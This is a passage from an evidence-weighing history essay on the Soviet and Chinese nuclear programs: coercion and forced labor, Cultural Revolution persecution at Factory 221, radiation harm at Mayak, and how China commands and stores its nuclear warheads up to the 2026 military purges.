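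The Soviet test rules out the argument that the danger came from putting a secret police chief in charge. The Chinese test may still seem to show that unchecked power produced the risk, and that only rulers who answer to nobody would fire a nuclear missile over their own people.

Geography explains some of the difference. Kulacki argues that the Chinese leaders had no other viable option, since they could not test over the open Pacific as the Americans did. But this is true only if they needed a full live flight. They could have kept to the plan Zhou had first accepted, with cold flights and an underground explosion, and settled for less certainty. The United States did so with its land-based intercontinental missiles, which it has never flown with live warheads.

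A later American episode better shows what outside checks can do. In 1974 the Air Force wanted to launch Minuteman missiles without nuclear warheads from their silos in Montana, over Idaho and Oregon to the Pacific. Politicians from western states objected, and Congress refused to fund the tests. The Air Force wanted a realistic test for much the same reason as the Chinese weapons scientists had, but people living under the path had representatives who could stop it.

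The remaining argument is narrower than the original. Unchecked power did not create the wish for a live test or prevent careful engineering. Zhou's committee asked hard questions about whether the missile would fail. But everyone on the committee wanted the weapon, and nobody outside it could ask whether the extra proof from a live test was worth the danger.

### The Red Guards and the army

In May 1966, two months after the committee approved the preparations, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a mass campaign against a party and state bureaucracy he thought was holding back the revolution. Intellectuals were among its main targets. Student groups called Red Guards denounced officials and teachers and often beat them.

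In 2014 an American journalist wrote that Red Guards had launched the October missile, perhaps without permission. Kulacki traced the claim to a study whose only source for it was an excerpt from Nie's autobiography, which describes a careful approval process. The leaders feared that the Red Guards would stop the test. Red Guards were taking over trains across China, and the managers of Factory 221 telephoned Zhou to ask him to protect the train that would carry the warheads. Nie also asked Zhou for an order forbidding wall posters, mass protests and "struggle sessions" (meetings at which a crowd publicly humiliated an accused person) inside the nuclear complex.

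The weapons work continued during the Cultural Revolution. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), China tested a hydrogen bomb design on 28 December 1966, two months after the missile flight. The full-scale test followed in June 1967, ahead of the Second Ministry's target of 1968. An official statement in Peking Review (1967) praised the people behind the December test as "urged on by the great proletarian cultural revolution". This was a political formula, since the physicists had worked out the principle of the bomb in late 1965, before the campaign began.

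The Academy of Sciences, which was building the satellite, had much less protection. Its leaders and those of the industrial ministries asked Zhou to put their organizations under the army. In March 1967 Nie and Zhou petitioned Mao to let the military take over management of the defense research institutes, and he agreed. Kulacki and Lewis write that this brought the whole space program under army control.

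The satellite project was reorganized under army control, but this did not save Zhao Jiuzhang, the scientist who had persuaded Zhou to revive it. Zhao lost his posts and died in October 1968. His death is usually described as suicide, though in 2007 the director of the institute he had once led published an article strongly suggesting foul play. His replacement, a young engineer named Sun Jiadong, dropped most of the scientific instruments Zhao had planned. The satellite launched in 1970 could do little more than broadcast the opening bars of "The East Is Red", a song in praise of Mao.

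### Yao Tongbin and the protection list

The missile ministry's staff had split into two hostile factions, which Chinese accounts call 915 and 916 after the September days in 1966 on which they formed. Each claimed to be the true followers of Mao, and they kept fighting after the army was given control of defense research. In June 1968 members of one faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a British-trained metallurgist who ran the ministry's work on missile materials. Wikipedia's *Two Bombs, One Satellite* also records his killing, and adds that Zhou intervened to protect other key scientists from struggle sessions.

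Zhou is generally said to have responded to Yao's death by ordering a list of leading scientists for soldiers to guard, by force if necessary. It is hard to establish who was on the list or how well it worked. The missile and bomb programs kept most of their best-known figures, including Qian. But the list, if it existed by that autumn, did not save Zhao Jiuzhang or prevent what happened at Factory 221 the following year.

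A list of this kind protected people because they were useful, as Beria had protected the physicist Lev Altshuler. Beria, however, could enforce his decision. Although Zhou ran both the government and the weapons project, the people attacking his scientists claimed to act for Mao, and formal rank was a weak defense against that claim during the Cultural Revolution.

### The persecution at Factory 221

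Up to 30,000 scientists, workers and guards lived at the plant. It was politically suspect because Soviet advisers had helped set it up. Rival groups there were soon fighting each other. The worst period began in 1969, the year of the border clashes with the Soviet Union and a nuclear alert in China.

Officials at the plant hunted for spies and saboteurs. That year an explosion killed four workers, a former technician told the Los Angeles Times. Such an accident would have been easy to present as sabotage. It is unclear how much the secret police bureau that Yin describes contributed to the arrests, but it already read everyone's mail, so an investigator looking for suspicious remarks would already have had material to work with.

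The best-known witness is Wei Shijie, a physicist who had arrived in 1964 at 23 and worked with explosives. The authorities held him and many of his colleagues for "quarantine and investigation", on charges of organizing secret groups for assassination and sabotage. He says he watched interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the plant's leading scientists, who died a few days later. Zhao names another victim, Wu Jilin, whom he describes as the director of the base.

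According to *Plant 221*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Independent, officials detained and interrogated about 4,000 workers, and about 50 people died by execution, beating or suicide. Both figures come from Wei, a physicist who was detained there and suffered himself. He could not have counted the prisoners across 18 workshops while detained, so he must have learned the totals from others or worked them out later. Other accounts that mention 4,000 victims may rely on him, so they do not necessarily confirm the number.

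Zhao writes that between 1969 and 1971 the authorities persecuted about 80% of the managers and about 90% of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians, but he gives no source for these percentages. "Persecuted" can include demotion, public denunciation and hard labor as well as detention, so his figures do not measure the same thing as Wei's. Zhao and Wei do agree that the campaign reached most of the people who knew how to design and build the weapons.

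Wei published his memories as an autobiographical novel, first on an internet message board from 2009 and then as a book in 2019. Zhao warns against reading every episode as literal history. For example, he found no evidence of the Beijing radiation accident that kills the hero's fiancée. But he finds that the main events match the available records. The best reading is that mass detentions and a number of killings certainly happened, dozens of deaths is plausible, and the exact totals are unknown.

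These accounts are hard to reconcile with Kulacki and Lewis, who count the Qinghai base among the facilities under army control and write that Nie managed, with great difficulty, to limit the damage there. That may be true of the first two years, when the hydrogen bomb was completed ahead of schedule, but it can't be right for the period after 1969. The persecution is the kind of subject that political vetting would have removed from the histories they relied on. Army control kept the trains running and the tests on schedule, but it did not stop officials from jailing and killing the plant's staff.

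The museum at the site leaves these events out, and some former officials have urged Wei not to dwell on them. Schools and media outlets still invite him to speak, usually to tell patriotic stories about the scientists' sacrifices.

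## Whether coercion made the Soviet and Chinese programs faster

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with Beria in charge of the program and tens of thousands of prisoners on its building sites. Coercion made the program faster only if the same program without coercion would have tested its first bomb later. That program would have had the same scientists, money, spies and uranium, in the same war-damaged country, but workers could have refused a posting or quit, and a manager who missed a deadline would at worst have lost his job.

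The comparison assumes that a Soviet program without coercion would still have had espionage, because Beria's officers didn't need to run the project in order to spy for it. They were already passing reports to Kurchatov while Molotov was in charge. The comparison also assumes that the bomb would have had the same priority. Stalin could pour resources into it while people went hungry only because nobody could vote him out, but removing that power too would mean imagining a different political system.

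### Five countries, two starting points

Other governments built the bomb without a police chief in charge, so the time they took is a rough benchmark. The comparison depends a good deal on the starting date, so the table uses two for each country, the date it first decided to pursue atomic work and the date it committed itself to building the weapon or the plants for it.

| Country | First decision | Full-scale start | First test | Time from first decision | Time from full-scale start |
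|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | September 1942 | July 1945 | 3 years 9 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Soviet Union | September 1942 | August 1945 | August 1949 | 6 years 11 months | 4 years |
| Britain | Late summer 1941 | January 1947 | October 1952 | About 11 years | 5 years 9 months |
| France | October 1945 | December 1954 | February 1960 | 14 years 4 months | 5 years 2 months |
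| China | January 1955 | August 1958 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | 6 years 2 months |

The American dates mark Roosevelt's go-ahead to his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, and Groves's appointment. The Soviet dates mark Stalin's research order and the decree that set up the Special Committee. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Britain decided to make a bomb in 1941, but its scientists then joined the American project, and ministers chose to build a British bomb only in 1947. France founded an atomic energy commission in 1945, with national defense among its stated purposes, but did not decide at that time to build a bomb. Its full-scale date, a meeting under Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France, is the least certain in the table because those present later disagreed about whether they had decided anything. The Chinese dates mark the leadership's decision and the start of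 construction at Factory 221.

The Soviet Union ranks second in speed whether the programs are timed from the first decision or from the full-scale start. China ranks third by the first measure and last by the second, and other starting dates would change the order further. Counted from April 1958, when Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test, France took less than two years and was the fastest, but only because its reactors had been making plutonium since 1956. Counted from July 1960, when Moscow recalled its specialists, China took four years and three months, close to the Soviet time.

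The Americans took over a year less than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, without stolen drawings, prison camps or proof that a bomb was possible. But the war had enlarged their economy and wrecked the Soviet one. The five cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the police, so it is better to consider the possible causes of Soviet speed one at a time.

### Priority, stolen designs and German uranium

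The Soviet police had all their powers between 1942 and 1945, yet the atomic project made slow progress. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Stalin, Beria and Molotov knew a lot about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency about their own project, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. A KGB officer attributed this to Beria's doubts. Stalin changed his mind after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The project could then draw on an arms industry that by 1943, according to Shamberg, was outproducing Germany and all the countries Germany controlled. The priority Stalin gave the project is the strongest single explanation of Soviet speed, because it changed most in August 1945.

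Historians have also long linked the Soviet pace to three spies in the Manhattan Project, and two historians, Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes, have since identified a fourth, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Shamberg cites several publications that estimate the American design saved one year. Holloway gives no figure in his interview, but he thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

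A saving of a year is plausible. KB-11 had solved its design problems by January 1949, the month the only production reactor broke down. If the designers had needed another year, the test would have slipped into 1950. A better design drawing would have saved little time, because the project was also short of plutonium from January on.

The spies also kept the project from pursuing a bomb design that would have failed. Klaus Fuchs reported from Los Alamos that some of the plutonium made in a reactor splits spontaneously. This rules out using it in the simplest kind of bomb, a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another, because the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos had learned this from samples, but the Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure. According to Shamberg, though, the stolen material did not cover how to detonate the charge,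 and KB-11 had to do a great deal of work to check that the rest was genuine.

Khariton, citing Kurchatov, said that the uranium oxide he helped find in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Captured stocks and the new mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia also supplied most of the fuel for the first production reactor in 1948, according to Medvedev. A chemical works at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which separates uranium metal from its ore. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The Red Army's occupation of Germany made all of this possible, and would have done so no matter who ran the project.

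German specialists probably mattered less. They worked mainly on enrichment (Holloway 2004, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*), while the 1949 bomb used plutonium. When Kikoin asked some of them for help with the failing enrichment plant, they looked around for a couple of days, said they could only have dreamed of such a thing in Germany, and had no suggestions. The exception was Nikolaus Riehl's group, which worked on the uranium metal that fueled the plutonium-producing reactors.

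These savings can't simply be added together, because work on the reactors and the bomb design ran in parallel. A year saved on one shortened the program by a year only if the other was ready in time.

### What copying cost

KB-11 began experiments on its own design in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 a group that included Lev Altshuler and Yakov Zeldovich reported that it was undoubtedly more advanced than the American one. The laboratory exploded the bomb on 24 September 1951, with a yield of 38,000 tons of TNT. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes it as an improved plutonium bomb with changes that Beria had kept out of the first bomb. Shamberg says it used enriched uranium, but he may have confused it with a uranium design that had the same code name earlier.

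Copying the American bomb delayed the Soviet designers' own bomb by less than the two years between the tests. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the crash program had left a very inefficient and hazardous production system, which the project had to fix before it could go on. The designers said only that they slowed work on their own design for a time.

Copying the American bomb was safer for people who expected punishment for failure. Designers with less to fear might have risked building their own, and they might well have tested it later than August 1949. But the Soviet design was lighter and more powerful, so it would have been a better starting point for an arsenal, which the Soviet Union was slow to build. By Shamberg's count, it had about 100 warheads in 1953, when the United States had 1,169.

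### Prisoners

The uranium mines offer the best case that forced labor sped up the Soviet program. In May 1943, under the civilian commissariat, the Central Asian works were producing four tonnes of concentrate a year. After the NKVD took over, Combine No. 6 made seven tonnes by the end of 1945, 66 tonnes by the end of 1947, and about twice as much in 1948.

It is hard to say how much of that growth came from compulsion. The combine had seven processing plants and eighteen mines by the end of 1947, and free workers with that much equipment would also have dug more ore. Prisoners made up fewer than half of its workers in 1950, but several thousand of the others were deported Crimean Tatars and Moldavians. The Moldavians gained the right to go home in 1948, but the authorities kept holding them for reasons of secrecy.

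The civilian commissariat had failed to find volunteers, but the sites were in a wilderness and had no housing. A government that put the bomb first could have paid people to go. The mines in East Germany offer some support for this. By the spring of 1950 the Soviet Union had sent most of its German prisoners of war home, and at the start of 1953 the East German and Czechoslovak mines still supplied almost half of the uranium for the newer reactors. (Czechoslovakia was by then sending its own political prisoners underground, so the German mines are the better evidence.)

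The American plutonium site at Hanford, in Washington state, provides a rough comparison for the construction of Chelyabinsk-40. DuPont, the contractor, hired a construction force that peaked at about 45,000 people, the same number that worked at Chelyabinsk-40 in 1948. Many of DuPont's workers quit. The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, about eighteen months after construction began. At Chelyabinsk-40, 10,000 prisoners arrived in July 1946 and the reactor started 23 months later. The comparison shows that a government could build such a site quickly, in a remote place and in secret, with workers who were free to leave. It does not prove that prisoners were slower, because DuPont had better machinery and a far richer country behind it.

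Other evidence on the productivity of prisoners is mostly unfavorable. According to a history of KB-11 quoted by Medvedev, prisoners who were freed there in 1948 and kept on as workers had no clothing and worked poorly. In a memorandum of 16 June 1953, ten days before his arrest, Beria proposed ending the forced labor system because it was economically inefficient. He had political reasons to pose as a reformer that spring, but few people knew more about the camps' finances. However, he was writing about the whole system, and the atomic sites had first claim on supplies and offered prisoners shorter sentences for beating their quotas. The police could certainly deliver thousands of people to an empty site at short notice and stop them from talking about it afterward.

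The police also ran prison design bureaus, where arrested engineers worked on aircraft and rockets. Andrei Tupolev and his team produced a successful bomber, the Tu-2, in one of them, and Stalin released him in 1941. This is weak evidence that imprisonment works, because the police had taken the country's leading aircraft designer out of his own office. A worse example comes from the atomic project, where Avraamy Zavenyagin wanted the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky for research on radiation. The police had already sent Timofeev-Resovsky to a camp, and he had nearly starved to death when officials found him in 1947.

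### Fear and the reactor repair

The reactor breakdown of January 1949 is the clearest case in which power over people saved time. The reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 held about 150 tonnes of uranium in some 39,000 small blocks stacked inside aluminum tubes. The tubes corroded and leaked into the surrounding graphite, and the operators shut the reactor down on 20 January.

Medvedev writes that Beria, Vannikov, Zavenyagin and Kurchatov could have the blocks dropped into the water basin below, as the designers had intended, or have men pull them out from the top, sort them by hand and put the sound ones back. Dropping them was safe, but it could damage the thin casings and make the blocks unfit to use again, and there wasn't enough fresh uranium for a second load. They chose the second option to save the uranium. The work took 39 days, in six-hour shifts around the clock. Efim Slavsky, the reactor's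 chief engineer, recalled that all the men at the site took part, including thousands of prisoners.

This saved somewhere between nothing and most of a year, though any estimate is guesswork. The safe procedure would have meant waiting for new fuel and then running the reactor for perhaps another five months. The old blocks may already have held enough plutonium for one bomb, but nobody could calculate that precisely.

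Fear was only one of the reasons people went into the reactor hall. Kurchatov knew the danger, and he went in first and sorted blocks himself. Slavsky wrote that the others didn't know the danger. Managers who had to tell workers the truth and let them refuse would have needed many more people, working shorter turns.

Beria's most famous threat, telling the enrichment specialists to prepare rusks (dried bread to take to prison), achieved less. Three months later their plant was still not making uranium fit for a bomb, and the project had none until 1951.

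Together, the mines and the reactor repair suggest that coercion may have brought the first test forward by some months, possibly by a year, though the evidence is thin. That gain is about the same size as the one from the stolen design, and much smaller than the difference between the program before and after Hiroshima.

### The American forecasts

The 1949 test astonished Washington, which has greatly improved the Soviet program's reputation. In October 1946 CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. British intelligence forecast January 1951.

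Steury, writing in the CIA's journal, traces the error mainly to estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and trusted them over newer evidence. In 1947 they had shipping records for the Bitterfeld calcium, which was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they concluded that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for so large a program.

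In June 1947 the analysts also worked out a worst case. They assumed that the Soviet Union had just started a small experimental reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would continue at the American pace. On that assumption, the earliest date for a single bomb was January 1950. But Kurchatov's reactor had started on 25 December 1946. Counting from that date at the same pace gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test.

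The Soviet Union took about two years and eight months to get from its first reactor to its first explosion, almost exactly as long as the United States. This was impressive for a country in ruins, but the Americans had kept the same pace without ever having seen a bomb work. Soviet scientists had the American design and knew that it worked, and their project used forced labor. The project was also late by its own timetable, since Kurchatov's first target had been 1947.

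### Hymans and the cost of interference

The political scientist Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, argues that coercion usually slows nuclear projects down. All seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, after about 17 years on average, even though the spread of the technology should have made the job easier.

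Hymans thinks bad management is the main cause of the slowdown. A bomb needs thousands of skilled people who cooperate, think for themselves and report problems. Rulers who drive them with fear and greed get blame-shifting instead, and the harder the rulers push, the worse the work goes. Kapitsa had told Stalin something similar in 1945. Hymans does not think money explains the slowdown, because China built a bomb during a famine while Iraq and Libya spent oil fortunes and failed. He thinks the nonproliferation treaty explains only part of it, because the slowdown began at least 20 years before export controls and inspections became strict.

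The argument that coercion slows weapons programs has two weak points. The first is Iraq, its main example. Carnegie Endowment (2013) summarizes the case that Hussein Kamel's takeover stifled a project that had begun to make progress, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in War on the Rocks that Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The second is the Soviet Union, where Beria threatened engineers with prison and the project still succeeded. Hymans replies, quoting Holloway, that the physicists kept their autonomy inside the police state, and he treats Soviet bureaucracy as a variation on the western European kind. This reply could be circular if a program counts as well managed because it produced a bomb.

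But the Soviet case mostly supports him. Beria left the technical choices to Kurchatov and protected Altshuler, and the authorities called off the campaign against modern physics. When the leaders overrode or ignored their scientists, they tended to lose time. In the summer of 1949 a conference at KB-11 recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb. Beria, preoccupied with the coming test, did nothing until President Truman announced the American program about half a year later.

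Coercion fell mainly on the laborers who dug and built. This does not contradict Hymans, whose theory concerns skilled work. Threats can make people do more manual labor, but they don't help anyone work out why a compressor keeps failing.

Hymans says the Chinese program did badly when Mao was bullying the party and well when the party restrained him. The Great Leap Forward supports the first claim. It overrode the Academy's cautious satellite plan and wrecked the economy so badly that in 1961 senior officials wanted to suspend the bomb program. The second claim is less convincing. Mao backed Nie Rongzhen against them, approved the two-year plan in 1962 and chose the date of the first test. The program did well when Mao supported it and left the engineering to Zhou Enlai's committee.

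Compulsion in China mostly meant assigning people to jobs. This probably saved time, because experienced specialists were so few that the Central Committee had to allot them by number. Assigning people did not require a police chief, and the United States had also used the wartime draft to send young scientists and technicians to Los Alamos. China received Soviet aid in the late 1950s openly and by agreement, whereas the Soviet program had received its foreign help from Fuchs through espionage.

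Zhou and Nie shielded many physicists and missile engineers through the first years of the Cultural Revolution, and the program completed the missile and the hydrogen bomb on schedule. The persecution at Factory 221 began two years after the hydrogen bomb test, so it could have harmed only the work on later weapons.

### Mayak and the Techa river

Workers at the Chelyabinsk-40 plutonium works, now called Mayak, suffered much of the harm caused by the Soviet Union's haste. In 1951 the average worker in its radiochemical plant, which dissolved irradiated uranium to extract the plutonium, received a radiation dose of 113 rem. About 100 rem can cause radiation sickness. Official figures that Medvedev cites record 2,089 workers with radiation sickness while the plant was establishing production.

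That count leaves out prisoners and soldiers, who had no dosimeters. In 1951 a plant doctor, A. K. Guskova, and a colleague treated 13 prisoners who had been digging a trench in radioactive soil beside the radiochemical building. Three had acute radiation sickness, and one of them had received a fatal dose. Nobody has counted the prisoners who fell ill after sorting uranium blocks in 1949. Medvedev thinks the repair killed more people than the emergency work at Chernobyl did, but there are no records to confirm his estimate. Some senior people also fell ill. Boris Nikitin, who ran the radiochemical plant and helped to identify the damaged blocks, died of radiation sickness in 1952 at the age of 46.

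The plant poured its liquid waste into the Techa river. Villagers downstream drank the water, gave it to their animals and used it on their gardens, and nobody told them what was in it. According to official reports that Medvedev quotes, the pollution affected 124,000 people, 28,000 of whom received high doses of up to 170 rem. Doctors recorded 935 cases of radiation sickness. The authorities moved about 8,000 people from 21 settlements, but not until 1955.

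The usual defense of all this is that the country needed the bomb as quickly as possible. Holloway notes that Arkadii Kruglov, an industry veteran who wrote its history, took that for granted. Urgency may excuse some of what happened in January 1949, but it is a poor excuse for an average dose of 113 rem in 1951, two years after the first test, or for leaving villagers beside the river for four more years. Warning the villagers would not have delayed any bombs, but it would have revealed that the plant existed.

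## Who commands and stores China's warheads, 1964–2026

Once China had the bomb, its leaders had to settle who would hold the weapons and who could order their use. They applied a rule Mao Zedong had set out in 1938, that "the Party commands the gun" and the gun must never command the Party. The People's Liberation Army therefore belongs to the Communist Party, and a political commissar shares authority with the commander of each large unit. The party's Central Military Commission heads the army. A state commission of the same name, normally with the same members, gives the party commission's decisions the government's authority too. Under the 1982 constitution, the chairman of the state commission has overall responsibility for its work, so a majority of members cannot outvote him.

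### The party's policy and the army's missiles

Premier Zhou Enlai allowed eight people to know the date of the 1964 test, according to ThePrint's extract from M. Taylor Fravel's book: the members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the commission's two vice-chairmen, and Peng Zhen, who ran the capital. The list can't have been complete, since the commanders at the test site also knew, but it shows how few of the country's leaders Zhou thought should be told.

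After its first nuclear test in 1964, China issued a statement promising never to use nuclear weapons first. Zhou Enlai discussed the statement with officials from the foreign ministry, the General Staff and the Central Special Committee, which had directed the bomb program. The editor of the People's Daily, a deputy foreign minister and a deputy head of propaganda drafted it for him. Fravel argues that the promise limited the generals to planning how to survive an attack and retaliate. The missile force's 1996 strategy manual mentions the promise eighteen times, and allows a nuclear counterattack only after an enemy nuclear strike and on the order of the Central Military Commission.

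China founded its missile force in July 1966, and the force answered directly to the commission. Zhou named it the Second Artillery to hide its purpose. Its first headquarters combined the artillery's missile staff with the headquarters of the army's public security troops, which the leadership was disbanding that summer. This was the closest China came to giving its missiles to a security service, but the public security troops were soldiers who had guarded borders and installations, and the public security minister gained no authority over the new force. In 2015 the party renamed it the Rocket Force.

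### The alert of October 1969

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. Border talks were due to open in Beijing on 20 October, and the Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet delegation's flight would be cover for a surprise attack, so most of them left the capital. Mao went to Wuhan. Lin Biao, who was defense minister, a vice-chairman of the commission and Mao's designated successor, went to Suzhou.

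On 18 October Lin dictated instructions to his secretary, Zhang Yunsheng, who phoned them to Huang Yongsheng, the chief of the General Staff. The armed forces were to disperse and hide their heavy weapons, speed up production of anti-tank weapons, and put commanders at their wartime posts. The Second Artillery was to be ready to launch at any moment. That evening Huang's deputy, Yan Zhongchuan, sent the instructions out as Vice-Chairman Lin's first order. Historians often estimate that about 940,000 troops moved.

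Lin died in September 1971, when his plane crashed in Mongolia as he fled China. The party then declared that he had issued the order behind Mao's back as a rehearsal for a coup. The best witness for the party's account is Wang Dongxing, the head of Mao's bodyguard, who recalled that Mao read a message about the order on 19 October 1969, looked displeased and burned it. Zhang Yunsheng's memoir instead describes an anxious man dictating precautions. Other people close to the events maintained that Lin had never called his instructions an order, and that Yan's staff numbered them because they expected to send more. The historian Jin Qiu also rejects the coup theory, though her father commanded the air force under Lin and went to prison after Lin's fall.

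All these witnesses had a reason to distort the story. They agree that Mao received word of the order, but not on whether he had a chance to stop it or learned of it only when the troops were already moving. The coup theory is the weakest of these accounts, because an alert sent to the whole army is a strange way to begin a secret plot, and Mao kept Lin as his successor for almost two more years. Lin more likely believed that the leadership's general decision to prepare for an attack authorized the alert. Mao's anger, if Wang remembered it correctly, is easy to understand, since he had just found out that someone else could move his army.

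A single vice-chairman could put the nuclear missile force on alert by having a secretary telephone the order, but the force was still far from a launch. The Dongfeng-2A missile used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews would have had to load it shortly before firing. It is not known whether any warheads left storage, or whether the crews would have fired on Lin's word alone.

In April 2026 the Chinese government told the review conference of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty that its forces now stay at a "moderate" level of alert and go higher only on the commission's order. But Lin was a member of the commission, so such a rule would have restrained him only if it also required the chairman's agreement.

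### From the mountain store to the missile

The Chinese army holds the country's nuclear warheads but keeps them apart from the crews who would fire them, whereas Beria's atomic agency kept the first Soviet bombs away from the army altogether. *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes the analyst Mark Stokes, who found that the missile force ran a central storage system under the strict control of the Central Military Commission, separate from the missile units in peacetime. Stokes attributed this arrangement to the warheads' political significance and the danger of an accident or unauthorized use.

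*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, gives the fullest recent description of who commands and stores the warheads. The Rocket Force has six numbered bases that operate missiles, and a seventh, Base 67, that oversees the central stockpile in a hardened site in the Qinling mountains. Most warheads are there or in smaller regional stores. Each missile base has an "equipment inspection" unit, separate from the brigades, that looks after the warheads assigned to the brigades in its area.

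If the commission ordered the warheads out, the inspection units would arrange the transfer and transport regiments would carry them by rail or road. At the three new missile silo fields, the brigade's own staff would probably fit the warheads to the missiles. Elsewhere the base would probably fit them before the missiles went to the brigades.

Kristensen and colleagues also list six alert stages, taken from earlier research. In the first four, the force goes from everyday readiness to a state in which chosen base commanders may launch as soon as a formal order arrives. In the fifth, a preparatory order gives the crews exact times, and launchers move to their firing sites. The sixth is the commission's formal order to fire. The list doesn't specify when the warheads leave storage, the most important step for custody.

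The Chinese government has confirmed only the general outline, that the commission alone raises the alert and orders a counterstrike. Researchers have inferred nearly everything about storage and transport. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, warns that Chinese military writers rarely use the word "warhead". They write "special equipment" or "national treasure", phrases that can also mean other things. Satellite pictures show tunnels, rail lines and garages, but not whether the tunnels hold warheads. The best supported conclusion is that China keeps its warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime, because researchers working from different kinds of evidence have reached it.

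The submarines may already be an exception. China has six that carry ballistic missiles, and they can't pick up warheads while on patrol. American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines carry warheads on their occasional patrols, but this is unconfirmed. If they do, the commission has given their captains and crews custody of weapons that it can't easily take back.

### More silos and a faster launch

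In its annual report to Congress, released in December 2025, the US Defense Department estimated that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. It said production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* compares this forecast with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate that China added only about 20 in 2025. To grow from about 620 warheads at the start of 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would need to add at least 75 a year. The institute counts about 34 Chinese warheads as deployed, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed.

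Kristensen and colleagues also arrive at about 620, but only by assuming that China has made up to 160 warheads for silos it is still filling. Since 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin, and it is adding 30 more silos for older liquid-fueled missiles. The Defense Department thinks that more than 100 of the desert silos now hold missiles. The federation's researchers studied images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though they may have missed it. Missiles can also be loaded into silos without warheads.

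American officials see the silos and new early-warning satellites as a sign that China is moving toward launch on warning, which means firing before an incoming attack lands. But Hui Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the size of the force has depended since the 1960s on whom China's leaders consider their main adversary, and that the strategy has changed much less than the numbers. Kristensen and colleagues also find little evidence that China has given up its promise not to strike first, and think it could keep its current strategy even with many new silos and better early-warning systems.

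Launch on warning would clash with the custody system, because a warhead that has to come by train from a mountain store could not arrive in time for a launch within minutes. China could load warheads early in a crisis, and Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would probably follow a period of tension long enough to do so. But moving the warheads would be dangerous, since an enemy who saw them heading for the silos might think China was about to attack.

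A training exercise in November 2021 shows the kind of decision that faster launches require of junior officers. Umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his men to launch from their current position. It isn't known whether the battalion had a nuclear mission. If it did, the army was training officers to act with an independence that the warhead system is designed to prevent.

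### The removals of 2023–2026

The party began removing the missile force's leaders in the summer of 2023. Three years later it had removed almost every member of the Central Military Commission except its chairman, Xi Jinping.

| Date | Who | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The commander and political commissar of the Rocket Force | Replaced them with officers from the navy and the air force |
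| October 2023 | Defense Minister Li Shangfu, a commission member | Dismissed him |
| October 2025 | Nine generals, including the commission's He Weidong and Miao Hua, and the naval officer who had taken over the Rocket Force | Expelled them from the party |
| May 2026 | Li Shangfu and his predecessor Wei Fenghe, who had earlier commanded the missile force | Sentenced both to death with a two-year reprieve |
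| January to September 2026 | Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department | Investigated them, removed them from the state commission, then expelled them from the party and the army |
| October 2026 | Nine more generals | Expelled them from the party |

The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported the sentences of May 2026 and says that Zhang Youxia and Xi had known each other since childhood and that their fathers had fought side by side. Of the seven men appointed to the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who ran its disciplinary work, remain, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). The party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in October 2026. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report, counts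 about 30 generals under investigation since 2023 and nine others who have disappeared from public view.

The dismissals, expulsions and sentences are established, but the reasons for them are less certain. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports the party's findings that the two generals formed cliques, were disloyal, and took huge bribes to arrange promotions. These findings come from the commission's own disciplinary body, and no court had tested the evidence when Xinhua published them, because the case was still on its way to military prosecutors. Accusations of forming cliques are also hard to assess from outside, because every general has protégés.

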